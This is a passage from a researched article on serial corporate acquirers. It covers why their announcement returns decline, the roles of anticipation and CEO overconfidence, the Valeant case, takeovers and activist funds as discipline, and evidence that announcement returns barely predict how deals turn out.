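Some of the decline could come from how researchers choose their samples. A firm counts as a serial acquirer only if it keeps buying, and it may be more likely to keep buying if investors liked its first deal. Suppose every deal has an expected return of +1% with a standard deviation of 9%, and only firms whose first return is positive buy again. Their first deals will average about +7.6% and their second deals +1%, even though the firms haven't changed. Real selection seems much weaker. Macias, Rau and Stouraitis (2022), in *Acquirer Types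 and M&A Puzzles*, found that the return on a firm's previous deal did not significantly predict whether it would stop acquiring.

### Overconfidence or learning?

Billett and Qian followed individual chief executives instead of firms in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (2008). They counted a chief executive as a frequent acquirer after two purchases of listed firms within five years. First deals had no effect on the acquirer's value on average, but later ones reduced it by 1.5%, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*. Chief executives whose earlier acquisitions had gone well were more likely to buy again, but their later deals lost money.

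Billett and Qian attribute this to self-attribution bias, the tendency to take credit for good outcomes and overlook the role of luck. The acquirers' share prices did well after some deals and badly after others, apparently by chance.

The chief executives bought more of their own firm's shares, net of sales, before later deals than before their first, which supports this explanation. Like the late option exercises that Malmendier and Tate studied, this buying fits overconfidence better than empire-building. *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (INFORMS, 2008) reports the researchers' advice that boards judge each proposal on its merits and not on the chief executive's past successes.

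Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2009), in *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions*, show in a theoretical model that rational chief executives who learn from experience should earn lower announcement returns with each deal. A decline alone therefore does not show hubris. Roll had earlier proposed the hubris hypothesis.

An invented example shows how learning can have this effect. Suppose each target would bring synergies of $100 million. A cautious chief executive who has never bought a company can't estimate synergies well, and so bids low to leave room for error. These first offers would leave the acquirer $40 million of the synergies, and one in four succeeds. With experience, the chief executive estimates synergies more reliably and needs a smaller margin. Later offers would leave the acquirer $25 million, and half succeed. The gain on each completed deal has fallen by more than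 a third, but the average gain per offer has risen from $10 million to $12.5 million.

In *Serial acquirer bidding* (2011), the same three economists tested for learning in successive purchases of large listed American firms. They found that both rational and overconfident chief executives, on average, adjusted their bids in response to how investors had reacted to their previous deals. An empire-builder who cares only about size would have little reason to do this, although one who fears dismissal might.

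The economists also proposed using the time between deals to study learning, since practice should make it quicker to evaluate and absorb a target. They published evidence on learning from these gaps in 2013. But a shorter gap isn't enough to show learning, because a chief executive who has become overconfident may also move faster by spending less time checking whether the next target is worth its price.

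### Running out of good targets

Sandy Klasa and Mike Stegemoller argued in 2007 that firms make a series of acquisitions in response to changes in their investment opportunities. If a firm buys the most valuable targets first, each deal will be worth less than the one before. Suppose a firm could buy five companies that would add 5%, 3%, 2%, 1% and −1% to its value. Managers who act for shareholders will buy the first four and stop, so their returns decline but never become negative. An empire-builder would also buy the fifth.

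This suggests checking whether later deals lose money, not just whether they earn less than earlier ones. In Fuller and colleagues' study, acquirers still gained on their fifth and later purchases of private firms and subsidiaries, as the shrinking-opportunities explanation predicts. But they lost money on later purchases of listed firms, as did the chief executives in Billett and Qian's study. Shrinking opportunities can't explain those losses unless managers misjudged when to stop.

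Morillon (2021), in *Serial acquirers and decreasing returns*, found that returns fall mostly within bursts of closely spaced deals. Over a firm's whole history, they follow what the paper describes as a sawtooth pattern with a downward trend. Morillon's tests point to temporary overvaluation, in which firms buy quickly while their shares are expensive, rather than to firms using up one set of opportunities and later finding another, which would produce a similar pattern. Returns did not decline among the most active acquirers.

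### Deals that investors already expect

Suppose a deal would change an acquirer's value by g, and investors think there is a probability p that the firm will make it. Before the announcement, the share price already includes p × g. Afterwards it includes all of g, so the announcement moves the price by the difference:

Announcement return = g − p × g = (1 − p) × g

If a deal lowers the acquirer's value by 1% and investors already thought it 80% likely, the share price falls by only 0.2% on the news. The other 0.8% was lost earlier, as investors came to expect the deal, so the announcement return doesn't include it.

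| Probability before the announcement | Return if the deal adds 2% | Return if the deal destroys 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | +2.0% | −1.0% |
| 50% | +1.0% | −0.5% |
| 80% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| 95% | +0.1% | −0.05% |

As a firm becomes known for buying other companies, its returns should follow the table's columns from top to bottom. Returns will decline for a firm that makes equally good deals each time, while a firm that makes bad deals will seem to improve. Anticipation can explain why returns for Fuller and colleagues' acquirers fell from +2.74% to +0.52%, but this simple version can't explain why returns for Billett and Qian's chief executives fell from zero to −1.5%.

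The formula assumes that investors correctly predicted what the deal would be worth. If they expected a deal worth e and got one worth g, the announcement return is g − p × e. Suppose investors were 80% sure of a deal worth 2%, so the share price already included 1.6%. If the actual deal is worth only 1%, the price falls by 0.6%, even though the deal is good for shareholders. A frequent acquirer's negative return may therefore mean only that a deal was worse than usual.

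Announcements of whole acquisition programmes avoid part of this problem, because investors can learn about many future deals at once. Katherine Schipper and Rex Thompson studied 55 firms that began such programmes between 1952 and 1968. According to Fuller and colleagues, these firms' shares had abnormal returns of 13% over the 12 months up to and including the programme's announcement, but reacted little to the individual acquisitions that followed. We would expect this pattern if investors anticipated the later acquisitions and thought the programmes would be profitable.

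The programmes may not explain all of the 13%. A year is a long window, and firms may announce ambitious plans because their business is already doing well. Investors also didn't price in everything at the start. Paul Malatesta and Thompson reanalysed the same data in 1985 and found that individual deals still had a significant effect on the share price.

Tunyi (2021), in *Revisiting acquirer returns*, tested the role of anticipation in a much larger sample of 16,048 American deals from 1988 to 2017. Tunyi used public information to estimate how likely each firm was to make a bid, then divided the acquirers into five groups by that likelihood. Over the seven days around the announcement, average returns were 5.4% for the group least expected to bid and 0.2% for the group most expected to bid. The estimated likelihood of a bid accounted for more than 81% of the decline in serial acquirers'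 returns.

Tunyi concludes that acquisitions generally create value and that the usual method hides it. The decline among serial acquirers fits this view, but the 5.4% is a poor guide to the value of a habitual acquirer's deals. Firms that surprise investors with an acquisition may differ from firms that buy every year, and may make better deals. Tunyi's statistical controls can account only for differences that researchers can measure.

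Tunyi also found that the shares of an acquirer's close rivals rose on the news, with a median gain of 1.5% for the rivals most likely to make acquisitions themselves and 0.5% for those least likely to. This suggests that investors expected the rivals to make profitable acquisitions of their own. However, some rivals may have gained because investors thought another firm might buy them.

Anticipation can distort the results even more over long periods. *The Real Merger Gains*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the finance professor Mohammad Irani, examines returns from six months before the announcement to six months after. Acquirers lose an average of 10.34% under the ordinary market model but gain 8.55% after Irani corrects for anticipation. Much of the gap comes from alpha, the share's average return when the market is flat. If a share rises for months because investors expect a deal, the market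 model can count that rise as part of the normal return and subtract it.

A difference in alpha of 0.075 percentage points a day would produce a gap that large over a year, but it would change a three-day return by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Irani's correction therefore matters much less for ordinary announcement returns. The correction also assumes that the earlier rise in acquirers' shares came from investors expecting the deal. Irani supports this by showing that the shares rose faster than those of similar firms, but they may have risen because the acquirers' business was doing unusually well, which may also make a firm more likely to buy another.

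### Four types of acquirer

If anticipation causes the decline, its effect should be largest for the firms whose deals are easiest to predict. *Solving Serial Acquirer Puzzles* (Macias and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 55,482 acquisitions by 8,640 American firms from 1989 to 2018. The figures here come from the paper's 2022 draft. Unlike most studies, it includes very small deals, because investors can infer from even a small purchase that the firm is likely to buy again.

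They identified serial acquirers using cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts firms into groups with similar behaviour, rather than by setting a threshold. They grouped firms by how many acquisitions each had made in the previous five years, how many separate bursts these fell into and how closely spaced they were. The classification used only past deals, so investors could have made it at the time.

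| Type | Pattern | Share of acquirers | Share of deals | Average announcement return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loner | One or two deals | 46.4% | 10.8% | +1.29% |
| Occasional acquirer | A few scattered deals | 26.2% | 17.5% | +1.10% |
| Sprinter | A short burst of deals | 9.8% | 11.9% | +0.76% |
| Marathoner | Almost never stops | 17.5% | 59.8% | +0.25% |

Marathoners, such as the network-equipment maker Cisco, were the easiest to predict. A marathoner that had made an acquisition in one year had a 73% chance of making another in the next, compared with 32% for a loner. But even on their first deal, when investors had less reason to expect an acquisition, marathoners earned less than other acquirers (+0.42%, compared with +1.38% for loners). One likely reason is the scaling effect that Schneider and Spalt describe, since marathoners were already about four times as large as loners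 by then.

Macias and colleagues estimated how many deals investors should expect from each firm over the coming year, a number they call λ (lambda). If each deal is worth V, the share price includes λ × V before any announcement. Once the firm announces a deal, investors know that the year's total will be at least one. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting events, the expected total then rises to λ / (1 − e^−λ), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The price moves only by the value of the increase, so the full value of the deal is:

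V = observed price change × (e^λ − 1) / λ

Suppose investors expect two acquisitions in the coming year. When the company announces one, their estimate rises from 2 to about 2.31, so the share price changes by only 0.31 of the deal's value. Multiplying that change by 3.2 gives the deal's full value. For marathoners, this adjustment turns a falling series of returns into a rising one.

| Marathoner's deal number | Average announcement return | Median multiplier | Average adjusted return |
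| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.42% | 1.25 | +0.53% |
| 2–4 | +0.25% | 1.45 | +0.84% |
| 5–9 | +0.29% | 2.02 | +1.39% |
| 10–15 | +0.22% | 2.63 | +1.32% |
| 16 and later | +0.17% | 7.20 | +1.88% |

The columns don't multiply exactly because the multiplier varies from deal to deal. When Macias and colleagues controlled for other firm and deal characteristics, marathoners' adjusted returns showed no significant trend in either direction, so it is safer to conclude that their returns do not decline.

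The observed returns fell, and the rise in the last column comes almost entirely from the multiplier, which grows as the firm makes more deals. Multiplying the observed return makes it larger but keeps its sign. If the average return on marathoners' later deals had been −0.17% instead of +0.17%, the same multipliers would have produced large and growing estimated losses. A small bias in the measured return could therefore reverse the conclusion.

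The method also assumes that investors expect future deals to be worth as much as the current one. Macias and colleagues checked this by simulating random differences in value, and got an average multiplier of 3.07, compared with 3.69 in their main results. But the simulated values were centred on the current deal's return, so the check doesn't cover the case that matters most here, in which investors expect a firm's next acquisitions to be systematically worse.

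Among the other three types, adjusted returns on large deals still declined. Macias and colleagues suggest this may be why these firms eventually stopped acquiring. That would fit Klasa and Stegemoller's explanation better than empire-building, since an empire-builder has little reason to stop when deals become less profitable. Very large purchases, worth more than $100 million and more than 30% of the acquirer's own size, lost an average of $12.1 million each. They made up 10.8% of loners' deals and 2.1% of marathoners'.

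Macias and colleagues doubt that managers could make 100 bad acquisitions over 20 years without shareholders stepping in. This objection is reasonable if each deal does obvious harm. But 100 small purchases that each reduced the firm's value by 0.1% would together reduce it by about 10%, and no single one would attract much attention. If investors also expected most of the deals, the individual announcement returns would be almost impossible to distinguish from zero.

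### Valeant

The drug company Valeant shows a different way announcement returns can fail as a warning. It made more than 100 acquisitions under Michael Pearson, who became chief executive in 2008. Valeant typically cut research spending at the companies it bought and raised the prices of many of their drugs. By 2015, it owed about $30 billion.

Investors welcomed Valeant's largest purchases. In May 2013, its shares rose about 13% on the day news leaked that it was close to buying the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb, for which it paid $8.7 billion. In February 2015, they rose about 15% after it agreed to buy Salix, a maker of drugs for stomach and bowel diseases, for roughly $10 billion. Valeant published its quarterly results at the same time, so the deal may not account for the whole rise.

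Valeant's shares peaked at more than $260 in August 2015. Politicians then attacked the company for raising drug prices, and reporters and short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) revealed its close ties to Philidor, a mail-order pharmacy that sold its drugs. By April 2017, the shares had lost more than 95% of their value.

Investors' reactions to these two purchases showed no sign of trouble. Correcting for anticipation would have multiplied the gains and made the deals look even better. Investors had valued the acquisitions on the assumption that Valeant could keep raising prices, and their reactions could not reflect what they did not yet know about Philidor.

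The collapse doesn't prove that each acquisition was bad, since it also reflected Valeant's debts and the way it sold its drugs. Valeant also isn't a clear case of empire-building, because Pearson's pay depended mainly on shareholder returns rather than firm size, which gave him a strong incentive to make deals that investors liked. The case is closer to Jensen's account of overvalued firms, in which managers use acquisitions to keep up the growth that investors expect.

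Allergan's managers saw the danger more than a year before Valeant's shares collapsed. When Valeant made a hostile bid for Allergan, the maker of Botox, in 2014, they argued publicly that Valeant relied on acquisitions and price increases for its growth. They had an obvious interest in defeating the bid, but they based their argument on Valeant's business and accounts.

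## What happens to firms that make bad acquisitions?

In the 1980s, firms whose share prices fell when they announced acquisitions tended to become takeover targets themselves, and many of the businesses they had bought were soon up for sale again. Chief executives are also more likely to lose their jobs after investors react badly to a deal, and some drop the deal before it closes. But most such deals go ahead, and firms that take over bad acquirers often lose money on them. Hostile bids have become rarer since the 1980s, and activist funds now do much of the disciplining of managers.

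### How a takeover can correct a bad acquisition

Robin Marris and Henry Manne argued in the 1960s that bad management gives outsiders a chance to profit. If managers waste money, the share price falls below what the firm would be worth under better managers. An outsider can then buy the firm, reverse the mistakes and keep part of the difference.

Suppose a firm would be worth $1 billion if it were well run, but its market value is $800 million because its managers have bought businesses that other owners could run better. A raider buys the firm for $900 million and sells those businesses. The raider and the firm's old shareholders each gain $100 million.

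This works only if someone can recover the lost value. If the managers paid $300 million for a business that is worth $100 million to any owner, the other $200 million went to the seller, and reselling the business won't recover it. The raider can still gain by preventing future mistakes. If investors expect the managers to keep making bad acquisitions, the share price already reflects those losses and should rise once someone else is in charge.

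The raider also has to persuade thousands of shareholders to sell. A shareholder who expects the firm to be worth $1 billion after the takeover has little reason to accept an offer that values it at $900 million. If everyone holds out for the full $1 billion, the raider profits only on shares it already owned. A 5% stake bought when the firm was valued at $800 million would earn $10 million, which has to cover the cost of the bid. *The Evolution of the Market for Corporate Control* (Burkart, Lee and Voss, 2024) shows that firms with only a little to gain from new managers escape direct takeovers for this reason. Managers can therefore waste a moderate amount without much risk of a hostile bid.

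### Bad bidders and good targets

*Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?* (Mitchell and Lehn, 1990) tested whether firms that make bad acquisitions are more likely to become takeover targets themselves. It followed 1,158 American firms from January 1980 to July 1988. Of these, 228 were targets of hostile takeover attempts, 240 were targets of friendly ones and 600 were neither. The remaining 90 included firms that had gone bankrupt or had bought out a threatening shareholder at an above-market price.

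The researchers then looked at 401 acquisitions that these firms announced from 1982 to 1986, each costing at least 5% of the acquirer's market value. The average three-day announcement return was −0.08%, which suggests that investors were indifferent. But returns differed depending on what happened to the acquirers, as figures from Mitchell's later summary show.

| Acquirer's history | Acquisitions | Later sold | Three-day return, all | Three-day return, later sold | Three-day return, kept |
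| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not a takeover target | 232 | 9% | +0.49% | −1.66% | +0.70% |
| Hostile target | 70 | 40% | −1.50% | −2.59% | −0.77% |
| Friendly target | 43 | 42% | −0.01% | +0.04% | −0.05% |

Over three days, only the acquisitions made by hostile targets lost money. Over a longer window, from five trading days before the announcement to 40 days after it, hostile and friendly targets both lost about 3.4%, while firms that never became targets gained 3.3%. The longer window is much noisier, and the friendly targets' loss is only weakly significant. Still, the two kinds of target may not have differed much, since *Corporate Performance, Takeovers, and Management Turnover* found no difference in share performance before hostile and friendly takeovers.

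By July 1988, the targets or their new owners had sold 41% of the targets' acquisitions. Only two of these sales came before a bid for the target. Mitchell suggests that some of the other firms may have avoided a takeover attempt by selling their bad acquisitions early.

Among firms that were never takeover targets, the acquisitions later sold also had lower announcement returns than those kept. The 21 they sold averaged −1.66%, compared with +0.70% for the 211 they kept, so investors seem to have recognized some failures years in advance. Evidence from these firms matters because a sale after a takeover does not independently prove that the original purchase was bad. A raider might choose a firm because its share price has fallen and then sell whatever is easiest to sell.

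Bad acquisitions can't explain most takeovers of the period. Only 48 of the 228 hostile targets (21%) and 29 of the 240 friendly targets (12%) had made a large acquisition from 1982 to 1986. About 27% of firms that never became targets had made one, although firms taken over early had less time to buy anything.

Undoing an acquisition that cost shareholders 1.5%, or even 3.4%, would also recover far less than a typical takeover premium, so bidders must have expected other gains as well. They may have targeted these firms mainly because they saw a bad acquisition as a sign of poor management in general.

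Mitchell and Lehn's results fit Jensen's theory that takeovers discipline managers who waste spare cash. They fit the hubris explanation equally well, because a raider can profit from reversing a bad purchase whatever the managers' reasons for making it.

### Goldsmith's bid for Goodyear

In February 1983, the tyre maker Goodyear announced that it would buy Celeron Oil for about $800 million. Goodyear's shares fell by 10% that day, according to Mitchell. Based on the company's market value at the end of 1982, this was a loss of about $260 million, or 32 cents per dollar of the purchase price.

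The financier James Goldsmith made a hostile bid for Goodyear in October 1986, saying that he would sell the petroleum business and concentrate on tyres. Goodyear defeated the bid by selling much of the petroleum business itself and borrowing heavily to buy back about half of its shares. Its long-term debt rose from $1.0 billion at the end of 1985 to $3.3 billion two years later. Over the same period its share price rose from $31 to $60. By the end of 1989 the price had fallen to $43.50, still above its 1985 level. Mitchell did not adjust these prices for the movement of the market, so they overstate the bid's effect if the market was also rising.

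Mitchell argues that the failed bid for Goodyear, which critics had called a waste, succeeded in the way that mattered because it forced managers to reverse their diversification. He credits Goodyear's debt for their later restraint. Most of the earlier mistakes were gone by 1988, so another raider would have found little to break up, but lenders would still examine any new project. When Goodyear announced a tyre plant costing up to $500 million that year, its shares rose by more than 4% in two days.

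Managers can also lose their jobs after a failed bid for their firm. *The Disciplinary Role of Failed Takeover Attempts* reports that firms that had survived a takeover attempt were 21% more likely to change chief executives within two years than firms that had not been targets. Goodyear also changed chairmen, but only because the old one had reached the company's retirement age.

### Who gains from buying a bad acquirer?

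Offenberg, Straska and Waller (2014), in *Who Gains from Buying Bad Bidders?*, found no significant combined gain for the acquirer and target when the target had a record of bad acquisitions. The combined return should be positive if such takeovers recover the value those acquisitions destroyed. The more a target had lost on its own acquisitions, the higher the premium its shareholders received, but the more the new acquirer's shareholders lost. These takeovers seem to have moved the loss from the target's shareholders to the acquirer's.

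This result does not contradict Mitchell and Lehn, who measured how investors reacted to the targets' earlier acquisitions, not what the takeovers achieved. The result suggests that much of the damage was irreversible, as it would be if the targets had simply overpaid. The threat of a takeover could still deter managers from making bad deals, even if the takeover recovers nothing.

Evidence on large firms casts doubt on how well this deterrent works. Offenberg (2009), in *Firm size and the effectiveness of the market for corporate control*, studied nearly 8,000 acquisitions from 1980 to 1999. Large firms were more likely than small firms to become targets of disciplinary takeovers, even though few buyers can afford them. Their chief executives were also more likely to lose their jobs after a series of poor acquisitions. Yet managers of the largest firms kept making the worst acquisitions.

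Deterrence works only on managers who expect to be punished. An overconfident chief executive thinks the deal will succeed and so doesn't expect punishment. An empire-builder may understand the risk but decide that several years of higher pay and status are worth it. Offenberg's results fit both possibilities.

The firms that carry out these takeovers may be building empires too. In the doctoral dissertation that was an earlier version of the study, Offenberg found that firms attempting disciplinary takeovers lost value on average, whatever the size of the target. Offenberg concluded that any discipline is probably a by-product of the buyers' desire to expand, rather than a deliberate attempt to recover the targets' losses.

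Phalippou, Xu and Zhao (2015), in *Acquiring Acquirers*, propose self-defence as an alternative motive. Frequent acquirers were a small part of their sample of targets, but purchases of these firms accounted for half of the overall negative announcement returns. Phalippou and colleagues argue that the buyers "eat in order not to be eaten", removing the threat from an acquisitive rival by buying it first.

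A defensive purchase can be as self-serving as other empire-building. If a rival would have paid a good premium for the firm, its shareholders would have been better off selling, but its managers might have lost their jobs. The share price should then fall, both because the firm may have overpaid and because its shareholders have lost the chance of a premium. The threat of takeover can therefore cause some bad acquisitions, although it is supposed to prevent them.

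### Dismissal

Shareholders can get rid of a chief executive through the board as well as through a takeover. Lehn and Zhao (2006), in *CEO Turnover after Acquisitions*, followed the acquirers in 714 deals from 1990 to 1998. Within five years, 47% of their chief executives had been replaced: 27% through the firm's own governance, 16% through a takeover and 4% through bankruptcy. The worse the announcement return, the more likely the chief executive was to be replaced.

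Part of this link may have little to do with the acquisition. If the announcement made investors realize that the acquirer's existing business was in trouble, the board may have dismissed the chief executive for that rather than for the deal. It is also unclear why the link did not depend on how the firm was governed, since one would expect stronger boards to react more firmly.

Lehn and Zhao found that boards were not significantly more lenient when a deal was paid for in shares rather than cash. They see this as evidence against Shleifer and Vishny's theory, in which paying with overvalued shares can benefit long-term shareholders even though the share price falls. A board that understood this would have less reason to dismiss the chief executive. But a board might still do so because it misjudged the deal or gave in to angry shareholders.

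Dismissing a chief executive does appear to lead to better acquisitions. Alexandridis, Doukas and Mavis (2019), in *Does firing a CEO pay off?*, found that the successors of dismissed chief executives made acquisitions that earned more for shareholders than their predecessors' had. Chance alone would produce some improvement, since boards tend to dismiss people after unusually bad results. But chance can't explain all of it, because the successors also did better than the average chief executive.

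### Deals that managers drop

The easiest way to correct a bad deal is to cancel it before it closes. Luo (2005), in *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?*, found that the market's reaction to an announcement predicts whether the firms go through with the deal. Luo's tests ruled out investors' ability to tell which deals will collapse as a full explanation. The relationship was also stronger when the deal was easier to cancel and when investors were likely to know something that the firms did not, as one would expect if managers were learning from the share price.

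Kau, Linck and Rubin (2008), in *Do Managers Listen to the Market?*, also found that managers were more likely to cancel deals that investors disliked. Managers responded more to investors' reactions when the firm had large shareholders and when the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price, though Kau and colleagues describe their evidence on managers' incentives as mixed.

Most managers go ahead with an acquisition even after a negative announcement return. Liu and McConnell (2015), in *CEOs, Abandoned Acquisitions, and the Media*, studied 636 American acquisition attempts from 1990 to 2010, each worth at least $100 million and each with a negative announcement return. The acquirers abandoned only 121, or 19%.

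| Average per deal | Abandoned | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement return | −8.7% | −7.6% |
| Chief executive's loss on own shares | $51.8 million | $5.9 million |
| News stories in the first ten days | 7.5 | 4.0 |

The share price fell only slightly further in the abandoned deals than in the completed ones. The two groups differed more in how much the chief executive had personally lost, both in money and, through press coverage, in reputation. Once Liu and McConnell accounted for these two losses, the size of the share-price fall no longer predicted whether the acquirer would withdraw. They conclude that managers listen to the market when it is in their own interest.

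A few chief executives with very large shareholdings account for much of the difference in dollar losses between abandoned and completed deals. The median loss was $500,000 in abandoned deals and $420,000 in completed ones. Press coverage is also hard to interpret, because a controversial deal attracts more reporters and may be more likely to fail for other reasons. Liu and McConnell controlled for rival bids and lawsuits, but there may be other causes they could not measure.

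If managers reconsider acquisitions because of losses on their own shares and news coverage, empire-builders are the least likely to do so. In Bakke and colleagues' study, executives with growth bonuses lost little on their own shares, and most of their deals were too small to make the news. Fear of dismissal may have more effect. Wintoki and Xi found that chief executives were more likely to abandon a pending acquisition after an acquaintance at another firm had unexpectedly lost their job.

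When acquirers cancel deals that investors received badly, their share prices tend to rise, and to rise more where the fall at announcement was larger. This shows that investors are relieved, but not that they were right about the deal. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen dispute that announcement returns measure a deal's value at all.

### From hostile bids to activist funds

Hostile bids were common in the 1980s but fell sharply between 1989 and 1992. Burkart and colleagues attribute the drop to a brief recession and the spread of takeover defences. The decline then continued more gradually, but still faster than the decline in the number of listed American firms.

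The poison pill is one of the best-known takeover defences. If a hostile buyer's stake passes a set level, all the other shareholders can buy new shares at a deep discount, which makes the takeover far more expensive. The Japanese machine-tool maker Makino recently adopted a pill against a bid from the motor maker Nidec. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hostile M&A Activity Could Spur Comeback of Takeover Defenses*, Nidec asked a Tokyo court to block the pill, failed and withdrew its bid. The article also notes that a pill prevents only hostile tender offers. A buyer can still make an offer to the board, or ask shareholders to elect directors who will remove the pill.

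Share classes with extra votes are much harder to get around. If founders own 10% of a firm's shares and each of their shares carries ten votes instead of one, they control about 53% of the votes. Nobody can then buy control or replace the board without their consent, however low the share price falls.

Burkart and colleagues doubt that defences and changes in the law fully explain the decline in hostile bids. An investor who wins control of the board can still make a tender offer, as Carl Icahn proposed to do at the utility Southwest Gas in 2021. And buyouts of listed firms by private equity funds, which often replace or closely supervise the managers, did not decline along with hostile bids.

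Their own explanation is that far more money is now available to investors who specialize in changing how firms are run. In the 1980s, an investor who found a badly run firm often had to buy it to profit from fixing it. Now there are many potential buyers, so it can be more profitable to buy a small stake and press for a sale to someone else. Studies they cite show that the number of activist campaigns in the United States grew from fewer than ten in 1994 to about 200 in 2018, and that activists tried to buy the firm themselves in only 3.2% of cases.

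Activist funds seem to target some of the same firms that raiders once did. Gantchev, Sevilir and Shivdasani (2018), in *Activism and Empire Building*, studied campaigns by 242 activist hedge funds from 1995 to 2011. In an average year, a firm had a 1.8% chance of becoming a target. The chance was about 40% higher if the firm had announced a share-financed acquisition in the previous three years that investors received worse than most. Badly received cash deals made no difference. Firms that had diversified were about 30% more likely to become targets.

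After an activist campaign began, the targeted firms were about a third less likely than others to make an acquisition over the next three years. The announcement returns on the deals they made were 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points higher than other firms'. They also sold more businesses, especially in the first year, and investors reacted better to those sales than to other firms' sales.

Funds may pick firms that are about to become more careful. To check this, Gantchev and colleagues compared firms in which a fund held an active stake with firms in which the same fund held a passive one. They also looked at cases in which a fund switched from passive to active in the same firm. In both tests, firms facing an active fund made fewer acquisitions, so the results don't come only from funds' skill at choosing shares. The tests are less convincing as evidence that active funds caused the fall in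 acquisitions, because a fund also chooses when to become active, and it may do so once it sees that the managers are ready to give in.

Cash acquisitions fell the most, as one would expect if funds make firms pay out spare cash or take on debt. Jensen recommended this remedy, and Goodyear adopted it to escape Goldsmith.

Activist shareholders ran a record 255 campaigns worldwide in 2025, and a record 32 American chief executives resigned within a year of a campaign (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism*, 2026). The figures for 2026 conflict, probably because the counts cover different campaigns and periods. Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) reports 184 new campaigns in the first half of the year, 20% more than a year earlier. *Wildest Campaigns of 2026* (Giblin, 2026) reports no change over the same period, and the Harvard Law School Forum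 on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) describes a sharp fall.

Many of these campaigns concern mergers, but the activist often wants the firm to sell itself rather than stop buying others. Demands for a sale rose by 29% in 2025, according to Diligent's *M&A Activism Campaigns Hit Five-Year High, Poised to Define 2026* (2026). *Preparing for M&A Activism in 2026*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, explains that a sale pays the activist a full premium at once, whereas improving how a firm is run takes years and may not work. An activist therefore has no reason to care whether the buyer overpays. If one bad acquirer is sold to another, the fund profits at the expense of the buyer's shareholders.

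Giblin reports that many activists were more willing in 2026 to oppose acquisitions whose price or timing they disliked. Opposition from the acquirer's own shareholders can be especially damaging to its chief executive. Shaun Mathew, a lawyer who defends companies against activists, told Diligent that when these shareholders vote down a deal, they are in effect saying they don't trust the chief executive.

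Hostile bids haven't disappeared either. Slaughter and May's *Takeover trends in 2026* (2026) describes hostile tactics as prominent in British takeovers that year. But hostile bids are still hard to complete. White & Case's *The year of the bear hug*, a review of eleven British bids, discusses three by bidders that already owned a substantial stake in the target. None had yet won the board's support or succeeded without it.

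## Does the announcement return show whether a deal was good?

A single announcement return is very weak evidence of whether a deal was good. In the largest test so far, of more than 47,000 acquisitions, the market's first reaction had almost no relation to how the deals turned out. An acquirer is usually much larger than its target, so news about the acquirer itself and ordinary price movements affect the return far more than the value of the deal does. Averaging over many deals removes the ordinary movements but not the effect of the news. Economists who have tried to separate that effect from the value of the deal disagree about whether acquisitions are better or worse than announcement returns suggest.

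### Reactions and later outcomes

From 1972 to 2021, three leading finance journals published about 219 articles that measured the value acquisitions create, and 92% of them used announcement returns. *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, Bhattacharya and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2026) tests whether this measure works by comparing announcement returns with four outcomes, using 47,543 acquisition announcements by listed American firms from 1980 to 2018. The figures here come mainly from the paper's January 2025 draft.

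| Outcome | Measure | Deals | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No goodwill impairment | No large write-down of the target's goodwill within five years | 6,128 | 85.2% of deals |
| Short-term operating performance | Acquirer's profit as a percentage of its assets in years 1–3, relative to its industry and its own past | 28,710 | −0.2 points |
| Long-term operating performance | The same for years 4–6 | 22,577 | −0.2 points |
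| Completion | The firms went through with the deal | 39,585 | 94.4% of deals |

Firms usually report only their total write-downs, so the researchers used the notes to the accounts to trace each write-down to a particular purchase. They could do this only for deals from 2003 onwards, after the accounting rules changed, that were worth at least 5% of the acquirer. When firms wrote down a purchase, they wrote off 57% of the price on average.

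Write-downs and operating performance were somewhat correlated with each other, at 0.13 to 0.67. Announcement returns had practically no correlation with any of the four outcomes (−0.01 to 0.02). For listed targets, combined returns predicted the outcomes no better. This weakens the idea that a fall in the two firms' joint value is better evidence of a bad deal than a fall in the acquirer's price alone.

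Announcement returns had a few statistically significant but tiny links to later outcomes. If the return was one percentage point lower, the chance that the acquirer would withdraw rose by only about 0.05 points. Returns were also slightly related to write-downs in the first year, operating performance in the first two years, and short-term performance after deals from the 1980s.

The researchers then looked for types of deals in which the announcement return did predict the outcome. They tested all four outcomes in 29 subsamples, defined by characteristics such as form of payment and type of target. In 19 of the 116 tests, a better market reaction was associated with a significantly better outcome. Chance alone would produce about three such results, so there is probably a weak relationship, although the tests overlap. But no subsample showed a significant relationship for more than two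 of the four outcomes.

A simple statistical model did better than announcement returns. Ben-David and colleagues built it from facts available on the day of the announcement, such as the acquirer's size, debt and recent share performance, the form of payment, and the target's relative size. They fitted it to earlier deals and used it to predict later ones. Of the tenth of deals with the lowest predicted chance of closing, 81.6% closed, compared with 99.0% of the tenth with the highest. When they predicted completion from announcement returns instead, the figures were 93.3% and 95.7%. The model predicted the other outcomes much less well, explaining only 3% to 4% of the variation.

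But investors knew many of these facts before the announcement. If a large firm with little debt is likely to do well, its share price should already reflect that, so investors have no reason to price it in again when the firm announces an acquisition. The model can therefore predict outcomes better than the announcement return does, even if investors judge every deal correctly.

Ben-David and colleagues reply that the information can't have been in the price, because it also predicted later share returns. Over five years, the 30% of acquirers with the best predicted outcomes beat the 30% with the worst by 8 to 11 percentage points. Sorting them by announcement return gave a difference of less than 3 points. But for this test they fitted the model to the outcomes of the same deals, which nobody could have known at the time. Firms with good outcomes also tend to have good share returns, so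 the method probably exaggerates the difference.

They also sorted deals into 16 types by payment, target, acquirer size and relative size. Investors reacted best (+2.8%) when small acquirers bought relatively large private firms and paid at least partly in shares. These deals had the most write-downs of any type and ranked 14th of 16 on the four outcomes together. The type with the worst reaction (−2.6%) ranked joint eighth. Across all 16 types, the correlation between the ranking by investor reaction and the ranking by outcomes is about −0.2, so the reaction was a poor guide to outcomes but not a consistently reversed one.

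### Should managers obey the market?

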